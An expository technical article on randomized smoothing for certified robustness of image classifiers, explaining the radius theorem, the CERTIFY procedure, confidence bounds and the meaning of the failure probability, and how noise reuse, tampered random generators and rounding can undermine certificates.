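# Probability over smoothing noise and probability over inputs in randomized smoothing

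## Smoothed classifiers and the three probabilities involved

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose answers provably stay the same when the input is altered slightly. It runs an ordinary classifier, most often a neural network that sorts images, on many noisy copies of one input and returns the class that comes up most often. The share of copies on which that class comes up determines a distance, and no alteration smaller than that distance can change the result. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method as a provable defence under the name PixelDP. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave it its present name and proved the formula for the distance that appears below. Results usually carry a confidence of 99.9%, and much of the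 confusion about the method is over what that percentage refers to.

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an image that an attacker chooses so that the classifier returns a wrong class, while a person sees nothing amiss. Undefended networks have almost no resistance to them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a standard network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a network correctly classifies both the original image and every perturbed version within a size limit, in this case a change of at most 8 steps out of 255 in each pixel value.

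Researchers cannot test every perturbed version of an image, so they run several strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. This count can only overestimate the number of robust images, because a stronger attack might succeed where these failed. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them. A certified defence instead provides a proof that no attack below a stated size can succeed. NIST lists randomized smoothing among the most promising mitigations, along with adversarial training (training on attacked examples) and formal verification, but notes that smoothing reduces accuracy.

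### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The ordinary classifier that runs on the noisy copies is the base classifier, f. It can be any function from inputs to classes; the theory assumes nothing about its architecture or training. The smoothed classifier, g, is the function

g(x) = argmax_c P_ε[f(x + ε) = c], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here x is an input and ε is Gaussian noise, made up of one independent random number for each pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. "argmax_c" means the class c with the highest probability, so g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of x. That class is called c_A, and the probability that f returns it is the top-class probability, p_A.

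Once f and σ are fixed, g is a deterministic function that always gives the same class for the same x. Evaluating g exactly would require averaging over all possible noise, which is infeasible when f is a neural network. In practice, g is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of x.

A larger σ lets g withstand larger perturbations but lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues measured smoothed classifier accuracies of 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

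Their central theorem is this. If p_A is greater than 1/2, then g(x + δ) = c_A for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. The radius is therefore close to zero when f barely favours one class under noise and grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

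The proof is short when there are only two classes. For a fixed perturbation δ, noisy copies of the perturbed input follow the original Gaussian shifted by δ, and g keeps its answer if f returns c_A on more than half of them. We know only that f returns c_A with probability p_A under the unshifted Gaussian, so we look for the worst case, which is the base classifier with this property that returns c_A least often after the shift.

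The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on choosing between two distributions, supplies the answer. The worst classifier assigns c_A to the points that the shift makes relatively least likely, and keeps adding such points until their total probability under the original Gaussian reaches p_A. For two Gaussians of equal width, the relative likelihood depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier is therefore a flat cut through the input space at right angles to δ, with c_A on the near side. The cut lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ, and at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ from the perturbed input. After the shift, this classifier returns c_A with probability

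Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, the guarantee holds for all of them.

With more than two classes, the full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up class, and the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, it can be replaced by 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to the short form, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This substitution never increases the radius, and it usually reduces it only modestly because most of the remaining probability tends to go to a single runner-up, as Cohen and colleagues observed.

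Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier derived a smaller radius from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much one record in a database can affect an output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) improved on it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* by using Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The radius of Cohen and colleagues is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger one from the class probabilities at x alone, because a classifier with the flat cut from the proof would be a counterexample. A particular g may still be much more robust than its radius suggests. Cohen and colleagues constructed a base classifier whose g returns the same class everywhere, so no perturbation changes its output, yet the formula can give a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

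If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 255, an attacker limited to that radius could change one value by 163, or a thousand values by about 5 each. If the attacker moves the input by 0.3, the probability that f returns c_A on a noisy copy may drop from 0.9 to about 0.75. At 0.5 it may drop to about 0.61, and it can't reach one half until the distance is 0.64. At any smaller distance, g returns c_A every time.

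The smoothed classifier g returns the most probable class, so it returns c_A at x even though f returns another class on 10% of noisy copies. That 10% is therefore not a failure rate for g, but it is the reason the radius is 0.64. If it were 1%, the radius would be about 1.16, and g would still return c_A. A system that ran f on a single noisy copy and returned the result would disagree with g on one query in ten at this input. The algorithm of Li and colleagues allows this kind of prediction when the user wants only a class and no radius.

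The guarantee also involves no probability over perturbations. It covers every δ shorter than R, however it was constructed, including any chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of f. The smoothing noise does not represent the attack either. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, some three hundred times the radius in the example. p_A is therefore not the share of small perturbations that leave the answer unchanged. Some other measures do put a probability distribution over perturbations, but they offer a weaker kind of assurance.

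### What is random and what is fixed

Discussions of smoothing also involve two probabilities besides p_A. One is over the finite set of noisy copies used to estimate g, and the other is over the inputs that a classifier receives. A subscript on each P shows which probability is meant.

| Probability | What is random | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| P_ε[f(x + ε) = c_A] = p_A | one draw of noise, ε | the input x, f and σ |
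| P_{ε₁,…,εₙ}[the procedure returns a false statement about g at x] ≤ α | the whole set of n noise draws | the input x, f, σ and the procedure |
| P_{(X,Y)~D}[g(X) ≠ Y] | an input X and its true class Y, from a data distribution D | f and σ, and therefore g |

Papers use different notation for these probabilities. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) puts the subscript ε on the noise probability, while Cohen and colleagues write P without a subscript, so the reader has to infer what varies. The 2026 paper also uses g for the class probabilities themselves, while Cohen and colleagues use it for the winning class.

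The top-class probability, p_A, is part of the definition of g, so drawing more noise samples does not push it towards 1. If p_A is 0.9, infinitely many samples would only determine that value exactly.

The failure probability, α, exists only because p_A has to be estimated from a finite number of samples. Lecuyer and colleagues note that, in their own version of the method, the robustness test has a failure probability only when the averages over the noise are estimated rather than known exactly. Likewise, given the true p_A, the theorem above guarantees the radius for g with no failure probability.

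We don't know the true p_A, only a count from a sample of noisy copies. The standard way to use the count safely is to compute a lower confidence bound, which is designed to exceed p_A only rarely. Suppose that f returns the same class on 900 of 1,000 noisy copies. The true probability might be 0.9, or it might be 0.88 with a lucky draw. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a common choice, is about 0.87 here if we allow it to exceed the true value in at most 0.1% of such samples. Using 0.87 in place of p_A in the formula gives a radius of about 0.56, whereas 0.9 would have given 0.64. CERTIFY, the procedure Cohen and colleagues use to obtain a class and a radius, relies on a bound of this type.

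The "one in a thousand" means that if somebody repeatedly drew fresh noise for the same input and recalculated the bound each time, at most one bound in a thousand would lie above the true value in the long run. The 0.87 itself is either below the true p_A or not, and Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives the standard caution that such a rule provides no guarantee for any individual estimate after it has been computed.

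A statistical test gives a false positive when it reports something that is not there, as when a medical test finds a disease in a healthy patient. In smoothing, a positive result is a certificate, which gives a class and a radius R and amounts to the claim that g returns that class for every perturbation smaller than R. A false positive is a certificate whose claim is untrue. Statisticians also call this a type I error, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes α as a preset bound on the probability of a type I error. Whoever runs the procedure chooses α beforehand, usually 0.001, whereas p_A is a property of the classifier at that input and has to be estimated. A type II error is the opposite mistake, issuing no certificate for an input at which g is robust. Type II errors make the method less useful but do not produce false claims.

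Estimating probabilities over inputs requires a different kind of evidence. To estimate how often g is wrong on photographs from some source, one needs many photographs from it, labeled with their true classes. A hundred thousand noise draws on one photograph don't show how often g is wrong on others. One also has to decide what the source is, and Lecuyer and colleagues conceded in 2018 that the literature had not settled which inputs are plausible in deployment. They followed the usual practice in machine learning and used a test set as a proxy.

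Even careful researchers can mix up the two kinds of probability. Li and colleagues, who used 95% confidence intervals, multiplied the resulting accuracy on test images by 0.95 to allow for estimation error. But this multiplication does not turn a limit on errors over noise at each image into a statement about a collection of images. If g is robust on no test image, and the procedure issues false certificates with correct classes at its full permitted rate of 5%, the product is 4.75%, while the true robust accuracy is zero.

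### Stable answers and correct answers

The theorem does not refer to the true class of x. A certificate concerns the stability of g's answer, which can be stable and still wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Position* with a classifier that ignores its input and returns one particular class with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives a radius of about 0.34 at every input, but on ten equally common classes the classifier is right one time in ten.

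They also draw a consequence for security. The radius bounds the distance to the nearest input at which the class changes, which is the distance to an attack only if the starting point is clean and its class is correct. If an attacker altered the image before it reached the system, the system may certify the altered image. The certificate then protects the wrong answer against small changes, including the change that would undo the attack. Researchers can check the true class in a test set, but users of a deployed system generally cannot.

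Cohen and colleagues call a prediction "accurate" if it matches g(x) and "correct" if it matches the true class. They tested PREDICT, their procedure for returning a class without a radius, on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. They used the top class among 100,000 noisy copies as the reference for g(x). The prediction was accurate and correct on 69% of the images and accurate but incorrect on 30%. PREDICT returned no class on the remaining 1%, and the share of inaccurate predictions rounded to zero. The incorrect predictions on 30% of the images don't count against α, because α limits only how often PREDICT returns a class other than g(x).

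## What the failure probability says about one certificate

CERTIFY takes an input x, a base classifier f, a noise level σ, two sample sizes and a failure probability α, and either returns a class with a radius or abstains. In most of their experiments Cohen and colleagues used sample sizes of n₀ = 100 and n = 100,000, with α = 0.001. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of x and run f on each. The class with the most votes is the guess, ĉ.
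2. Draw n fresh noisy copies, run f on each, and count the votes for ĉ. Call this count k.
3. From k and n, compute a lower confidence bound L on the probability that f returns ĉ.
4. If L is greater than 1/2, return ĉ and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

The first round can be small because f usually returns the same class for most noisy copies of the input. The second round takes nearly all of the running time. On one graphics card, CERTIFY took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. The design has changed little since 2019. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a small pilot sample followed by a much larger one as typical practice, and *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same two rounds to certify perceptual hashes, short fingerprints for recognizing copies of an image.

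Suppose σ = 0.5 and f returns ĉ on 90,000 of the 100,000 fresh copies. Then L is about 0.897 and the radius is about 0.632. Using the raw frequency of 0.9 in place of L would give a radius of about 0.641. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that a certificate computed from the raw frequency is only asymptotically valid, meaning it becomes reliable as the number of samples grows without limit.

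With these settings, CERTIFY also abstains unless ĉ gets at least 50,490 votes. A bare majority of 50,001 is not enough, because a class with a true probability just below one half would often get that many.

### The lower confidence bound

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. Write Bin(n, q) for the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability q. The bound is

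L = inf{q : P[Bin(n, q) ≥ k] > α},

where "inf" means the lower end of the set of values q that satisfy the condition. If the true probability were below L, a count of k or more would be an event of probability α or less, so the bound rules such values out. Software usually computes L as a quantile of a Beta distribution, the value below which a share α of that distribution lies, with parameters k and n − k + 1.

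L exceeds the true probability p with probability at most α. If L exceeds p, then p is one of the values that the bound has ruled out, which means that k is so high that P[Bin(n, p) ≥ k] ≤ α. The chance of drawing a count this high is at most α. The argument uses no approximation and works for any number of samples.

Simpler bounds than Clopper–Pearson need more samples to certify the same radius when the vote is lopsided. Hoeffding's bound subtracts the same margin from every observed frequency, about 0.006 with n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The Clopper–Pearson margin shrinks as the frequency approaches 1, where small differences in probability have the largest effect on the radius. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example with σ = 0.5 in which all 100,000 copies agree. Hoeffding's bound gives a radius of 1.26, and the Clopper–Pearson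 bound gives 1.9.

### Proof of the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that, with probability at least 1 − α over the randomness in CERTIFY, if CERTIFY returns a class ĉ and a radius R, then g(x + δ) = ĉ for every δ shorter than R.

For the proof, we fix the input x and the outcome of the first round. Then ĉ is a particular class, and f returns it on a noisy copy of x with some unknown probability p. The second-round copies are independent of the first round, so k follows Bin(n, p), and L exceeds p with probability at most α. This bound holds whichever class the first round produced, so it also holds on average over first rounds.

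The other half of the proof shows that a certificate can be false only if L exceeds p. Suppose L ≤ p and CERTIFY does not abstain. Then 1/2 < L ≤ p, so f returns ĉ on more than half of all noisy copies, and ĉ is the top class, c_A. By the theorem on the radius, g returns ĉ for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). The returned radius, σΦ⁻¹(L), is no larger than that, so the certificate is true.

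The proof does not require the first guess to be right. If the guess is wrong, CERTIFY almost always abstains rather than returning a false answer. For example, if f returns one class with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, a first round of 100 copies picks the wrong class about 2% of the time. When that happens, the wrong class gets about 40,000 of the 100,000 votes in the second round, and CERTIFY abstains.

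The proof depends on the fresh samples in step 2. If we picked the winning class and computed the bound from the same votes, the winner's count would be the highest of several counts, which tends to be high partly because of luck. It would therefore not follow Bin(n, p), as the count for a class chosen beforehand does.

If f returns each of two classes on half of the noisy copies of an input, a given class gets the required 50,490 votes with probability 0.00098. With fresh samples, only the class chosen in the first round can be certified, so the probability of a certificate is also 0.00098, just within α. That probability doubles to 0.00196 if a single batch is used both to choose the class and to count its votes, because either class can then be certified.

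For CERTIFY, the failure probability can at most double, because at most two classes can have probabilities close to one half. It can grow much more in procedures that don't require a majority. If f returned each of 1,000 classes equally often and we computed a bound for the winner of a single batch of 100,000, that bound would exceed the true probability of 0.001 in more than half of all batches. CERTIFY would abstain here, but some procedures also bound the runner-up's probability and can certify a class with less than half of the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents one such procedure, which uses separate samples for selection and estimation and divides the permitted risk among its bounds. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives the general rule that one must either fix the event whose probability is bounded independently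 of the samples or use a method that covers all the candidate events at once.

### Before and after the noise draw

In Proposition 2, the condition "if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius" is part of the event that has probability at least 1 − α. That event happens when CERTIFY returns a true certificate, and it also happens when CERTIFY abstains. For a fixed input, the guarantee is therefore

P_{noise}[CERTIFY returns a certificate and the certificate is false] ≤ α.

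The condition that a run returns a certificate is inside the proposition's probability statement. It is easy to misread the proposition by moving that condition outside, but the proposition does not show that at most one in a thousand of the returned certificates is false.

Suppose an input lies so close to the boundary between two classes that f returns each of them on almost exactly half of the noisy copies, and a tiny perturbation changes g's answer. CERTIFY abstains on more than 999 runs in 1,000. On the rest, the sampled counts happen to put L above 1/2, and CERTIFY issues a false certificate. The limit α holds at this input, even though every certificate issued there is false. At another input, f might return the same class on every noisy copy, so that CERTIFY issues a true certificate on every run. The chance that an issued certificate is false is therefore 100% at the first input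 and zero at the second, not 0.1% at either.

Someone who holds a certificate does not know which kind of input it came from. L either exceeds p or does not, and Voráček's caution about individual estimates applies. Assigning a probability to that certificate would also require knowing how common the different kinds of input are, and noise samples around one input do not contain that information. The share of false certificates among many issued ones is a separate question.

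Once a certificate has been issued, an adversarial example either exists within its radius or doesn't. If one exists, an attacker who searches well enough will find it, and a small failure probability α offers no protection. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) overlooks this when it says that the probability of finding an adversarial example within a certified radius is below 0.1% when α is 0.001. Cohen and colleagues' wording is safer because it applies the 0.1% to a run of CERTIFY, as the probability that the run returns too large a radius.

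### An overshoot is not always a false certificate

The proof bounds the chance that L exceeds p. A certificate is false only if g also changes its answer somewhere within the returned radius, and g is often robust well beyond the radius the formula gives.

When L does exceed p, the excess is usually tiny. With p = 0.9 and 100,000 samples, the average overshoot is about 0.0003, which makes the radius too large by less than 0.001 if σ = 0.5. The certificate is false only if g's answer changes between the radius computed from p and the slightly larger certified radius. To test how far beyond the certified radius g's answer holds in practice, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at images they had certified. They found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%. A stronger attack might have found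 more, but for most images g's answer probably does not change just outside the certified radius.

If f is a linear classifier with two classes, which divides the input space with a single flat boundary, then g is identical to f, and the formula with the true probability gives the exact distance to the boundary. Every overshoot therefore produces a false certificate. Replacing α with a smaller number thus requires more information about f, although for a typical neural network the chance of a false certificate is probably well below α.

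### Returned radii and radii fixed in advance

People use CERTIFY to claim either that g is robust at the returned radius R, or that g is robust at a radius r chosen before drawing any noise. They make the second claim only if R is at least r. Voráček notes that this is by far the more common claim in the robustness literature. The error probability is at most α for both claims, but the actual probabilities differ enormously.

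The table gives approximate values for a linear base classifier with two classes, σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The first column is the true probability p of the guessed class. The second is the exact distance at which g's answer changes.

| True p | Exact radius | Chance that CERTIFY returns a false certificate | Chance of a false claim at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | none, since g gives the other class | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | practically zero |
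| 0.838 | 0.493 | just under 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.840 | 0.497 | just under 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ |
| just below 0.84134 | just below 0.5 | just under 0.001 | just under 0.001 |
| 0.900 | 0.641 | just under 0.001 | zero, since the claim is true |
| 0.99995 | 1.945 | zero | zero, since the claim is true |

The chance that the returned radius is too large stays close to α over almost the whole range of p above one half. The radius depends on the sample, so any count in the top 0.1% of its distribution gives a radius that is slightly too large, wherever that distribution is centred.

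A radius fixed in advance does not depend on the vote count. To certify r = 0.5, the lower bound on p has to reach Φ(0.5/0.5), or about 0.841, which takes about 84,490 votes. If the true p is just below 0.841, a count in the top 0.1% of its distribution is enough to certify this radius wrongly. If p is 0.838, the expected count is 83,800, and the count would have to be almost six standard deviations above that. The chance of this is about one in a billion, even though the claimed radius would be only 0.007 too large.

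In the first row of the table, which is the most extreme, a class with a true probability of 0.49 gets 49,000 votes on average. A certificate at any positive radius requires 50,490, more than nine standard deviations above that mean. A first-round mistake is therefore almost harmless unless the two classes are very nearly tied.

Voráček gives a similar calculation for the opposite mistake, failing to confirm a true claim. If the true probability is 0.5 and the question is whether it exceeds 0.4, 1,000 samples give the wrong answer with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁹. For a fixed threshold, both kinds of error are concentrated at inputs whose true probability is close to the threshold.

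This does not justify quoting 10⁻⁹ for a particular input, because that would require knowing p. Anyone who wants a number smaller than 0.001 can choose a smaller α before drawing the noise, which reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000 and σ = 0.5, reducing α from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the radius from 0.632 to about 0.628. Cohen and colleagues also found that their ImageNet results were not very sensitive to α.

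### Unanimous votes

The last row of the table has an error probability of exactly zero, which follows from the highest value that L can take. If all n copies vote for ĉ, then k = n and P[Bin(n, q) ≥ n] = qⁿ. Setting qⁿ = α gives

L = α^(1/n).

For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the highest lower bound L that any sample can produce is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.81σ. If the true probability is above this maximum, L can't exceed the true probability, so every certificate at that input is true.

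The same ceiling limits the radius CERTIFY can certify. Even if f returned one class everywhere, so that no perturbation could change g's output, 100,000 samples would give a radius of 3.81σ. If one sample were classified differently, the radius would fall to about 3.74σ. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, all classified the same way. Cohen and colleagues give the number as roughly 10⁵, and Dahiya and colleagues repeat it, but this is right only as an order of magnitude. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

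With σ = 0.5 and their other settings, Cohen and colleagues could certify a radius of at most 1.91. They certified the correct class at a radius of 1.5 for 29% of ImageNet test images, and at a radius of 2 for none. The drop to zero results from the sample size and does not mean that g becomes vulnerable at that distance.

### The randomized Clopper–Pearson bound

The standard bound is more conservative than necessary. With n samples, the count can take only n + 1 values, so L can take only n + 1 values too. As Voráček explains, the chance of an overshoot can equal α at no more than n + 1 values of p and is lower everywhere else.

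Voráček illustrates this with two samples and α = 0.05. The lower bound L is 0 if neither sample is a success, 0.025 if one is, and 0.224 if both are. When the true p is just below 0.224, L exceeds p only if both samples succeed, which has probability 0.05. When p is 0.1, this probability is 0.01, a fifth of the permitted α. When p is above 0.224, L never exceeds p.

The remedy is to add a little randomness to the bound itself. Draw a number W uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

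L_W = inf{q : P[Bin(n, q) > k] + W · P[Bin(n, q) = k] > α}.

If W = 1, this is the standard bound for the count k, and as W falls towards 0, it rises to the standard bound for k + 1. The extra draw lets the bound take values between the n + 1 standard ones. In the example with two samples and a true p of 0.5, the bound overshoots only if both samples succeed and W is at most 0.2. The probability of this is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is exactly α.

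Voráček proves that the randomized bound overshoots with probability exactly α for every p, and that no other bound with the same guarantee is better at excluding values below the true one. In tests on CIFAR-10, the randomized bound gave slightly stronger certificates, mostly at the largest radii, where the standard bound reaches its maximum value. At other radii there is little to gain with 100,000 samples, because the possible values of L are very close together.

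The unanimous case shows the drawback of this efficiency. When all n copies agree, L_W = (α/W)^(1/n). With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the radius is 3.81σ if W = 1, about 3.84σ if W = 0.5 and about 4.07σ if W = 0.01. If W is 0.001 or less, the bound reaches 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius.

An infinite radius is almost certainly unjustified, and anyone who sees the value of W can tell that it came from a lucky draw. The procedure still satisfies its guarantee, because such draws happen with probability at most α. So α describes the procedure before it runs and can be useless for judging a single result.

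### Conditions on the noise and the arithmetic

The limit α depends on assumptions about how the noise is generated and how the computer handles it. If one of these assumptions fails, certificates can be false at a rate much higher than α, and drawing more samples does not fix the problem.

The failure probability applies only if the noise is independent of the input. For each input, at most 0.1% of noise draws lead to a false certificate, but an attacker who knows the draw in advance can look for an input at which that draw is misleading. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied a version of smoothing that reuses the same noise for every prediction. They concluded that a robustness certificate for this version cannot be justified if the attacker knows the noise. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, however,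 attacks on it succeeded about as often as attacks on ordinary smoothing once each prediction used at least five noisy copies of the input. Reusing the noise therefore invalidates the proof but may do little practical harm.

The same noise can be reused across inputs if the inputs are chosen before the noise is drawn. Voráček and Hein draw one set of noise and apply it to every image in a test set, which cuts the time per ImageNet image from 129 seconds to under 9 in their implementation. Each certificate still fails with probability at most α, but failures on different images are no longer independent, so one unlucky draw can make many certificates fail at once.

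The base classifier's output on each noisy copy also can't depend on earlier calls, though it may be random. Voráček and Hein describe a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class from then on. During those first million calls, CERTIFY would get unanimous votes and issue a large radius for a class that the classifier later stops returning.

A third requirement is a sound random number generator. Computers calculate "random" numbers deterministically, but the theorem holds only if those numbers behave like independent Gaussian draws. Dahiya and colleagues tampered with a widely used generator and ran CERTIFY on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Some radii were up to 81 times as large as those computed with untampered noise, and the randomness tests that NIST recommends did not detect the tampering. The factor of 81 is a ratio of computed radii and does not measure successful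 attacks, but the inflated radii are unproven. The attack requires access to the victim's software or hardware, which is a strong assumption.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding noise to an image introduces a small rounding error in each value. These errors can leave traces of the original image in the noisy copy, and a base classifier can respond to those traces. The proof of the radius, however, relies on noisy copies of neighbouring inputs being hard to tell apart. Voráček and Hein calculate that many CIFAR-10 images have a neighbour, differing by at most 2 steps out of 255 in each value, such that a noisy copy of the original has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the neighbour. For such a pair, the votes at one image give almost no information about the votes at the other.

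They built classifiers that exploit this. One received a certified radius of 1.26 at a point, although g gives a different class at a distance of 0.82 from it. Another, on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, was certified as correct within radius 3 on all of the first 1,000 test images, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The lower confidence bound worked as intended in both cases. The error came from converting the bound to a radius, a step that α does not cover.

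Voráček and Hein designed these classifiers to fail, and they found no comparable failures in ordinary trained networks. A more alarming paper they discuss, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), reports rounding attacks that find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network checked by a prominent verifier. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the paper's results on randomized smoothing. They object that the attack treated a simple majority vote at the perturbed input as g's output. Such a vote is only an estimate, so refuting a certificate requires a confidence bound at the perturbed input as well. The attack also tried many perturbations, and with enough attempts chance alone will produce a wrong majority.

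Their repair removes the question for images, whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. It rounds each noisy copy to a coarse grid before passing it to f, and draws the rounded values directly using random integers, so no uncontrolled rounding occurs. The only remaining assumption about randomness is access to fair coin tosses. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, the repaired and standard procedures each certified 50.2% of the images at radius 0.5. On the example with a different class at distance 0.82, the repaired procedure returns a radius of 0.6.

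## Several statistical tests on one input

CERTIFY uses all of the allowed failure probability α for a single Clopper–Pearson bound. Many newer procedures need several bounds to return a result, for example because they also bound the probability of the runner-up class or label every pixel of an image. If each bound can fail with probability 0.001, a certificate that relies on all of them can fail with a higher probability.

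A user can create the same problem without changing CERTIFY. Suppose each run on a particular input has a chance of just under 0.001 of returning too large a radius. A user who runs CERTIFY ten times on that input, with fresh noise for each run, and keeps the largest radius will get a false certificate almost 1% of the time.

### The family-wise error rate

The family-wise error rate of a set of tests is the probability that at least one of them gives a false positive. By the union bound, it is at most the sum of the tests' individual false-positive probabilities. This holds however the tests depend on one another, so it applies even when smoothing procedures reuse the same noisy copies for several tests, as they often do.

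The Bonferroni correction follows directly. To keep the family-wise error rate of m tests at or below α, run each test at level α/m.

Holm's correction achieves the same limit but accepts more claims. It uses each claim's p-value, which is the probability of seeing evidence at least as strong as that observed if the claim were false. In smoothing, the claim is usually that f returns ĉ with probability above some threshold q, and if ĉ gets k of n votes, the p-value is P[Bin(n, q) ≥ k]. The procedure sorts the p-values in increasing order and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), and so on up to α. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its level and accepts only the claims before that point.

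Here are four tests with a permitted family-wise error rate of 0.05:

| p-value | Bonferroni level | Bonferroni accepts | Holm level | Holm accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.0125 | yes |
| 0.013 | 0.0125 | no | 0.0167 | yes |
| 0.02 | 0.0125 | no | 0.025 | yes |
| 0.04 | 0.0125 | no | 0.05 | yes |

Bonferroni accepts one claim and Holm accepts all four. Holm's procedure tests the smallest p-value first, so if that value had been 0.0126 instead of 0.001, the procedure would have stopped there and accepted nothing.

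Holm's procedure keeps the probability of any false positive at or below α = 0.05, even though its last test runs at the full 0.05. Suppose that m₀ of the m claims are false, and consider the first false claim that the procedure reaches. At that step all m₀ false claims remain untested, so the level is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ false claims to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the union bound, this happens with probability at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

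### Separate bounds for many classes

CERTIFY can't certify a class that gets less than half of the votes. The full formula for the radius, which also uses the runner-up's probability, p_B, has no such restriction. If σ = 0.5 and the true probabilities are p_A = 0.48 and p_B = 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.198, but CERTIFY would almost always abstain. The full formula is harder to use because the runner-up isn't known beforehand, so an upper bound on p_B has to hold for whichever rival is the strongest.

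*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* starts from the direct solution, which computes a bound for each of the c classes at level α/c. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each bound may then fail with a probability of only one in a million. The paper's cheaper alternative groups the classes before testing them:

1. Draw a small first sample. Give the class with the most votes and the runner-up a bucket each, and put all other classes into a shared bucket.
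2. If the shared bucket has more votes than the runner-up, move its largest class into a bucket of its own. Repeat until the shared bucket no longer has more votes than the runner-up.
3. Draw a fresh sample. Compute a lower bound for the leading class and an upper bound for every other bucket, each at level α/c*, where c* is the number of buckets.
4. Use the highest of the upper bounds in place of p_B.

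An upper bound on the total probability of the shared bucket is also an upper bound on the probability of each class in it, so one test covers all the small classes. In the paper's experiments, c* was typically between 3 and 5.

This makes only a modest difference to a single radius. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and 10,000 fresh copies give 4,800 votes to the leading class, 2,000 to the runner-up, 1,700 to a third class and 1,500 to all the rest. The radius is about 0.174 with four buckets and about 0.166 with 1,000 separate bounds. Even dividing α by 1,000 has little effect here because a confidence bound widens slowly as its permitted error shrinks, roughly with the square root of log(1/α).

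The experiments used 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. Separate bounds for all classes certified more images than CERTIFY's single bound when the noise was strong and the votes spread over many classes, but the single bound certified more when one class dominated. The bucket method came close to the better of the two in both situations and beat both in intermediate cases, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It needs no extra runs of the network.

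The paper also criticizes Voráček for dividing α between only two bounds, one for the leading class and one for the rival with the most votes. It argues that a level of α/2 is too large when there are more than two classes, and gives a counterexample in which bounds at the wrong level fail too often. The objection is right if the procedure needs the bounds for all classes to hold at once, or if it picks the leading class from the same votes it uses for the bounds.

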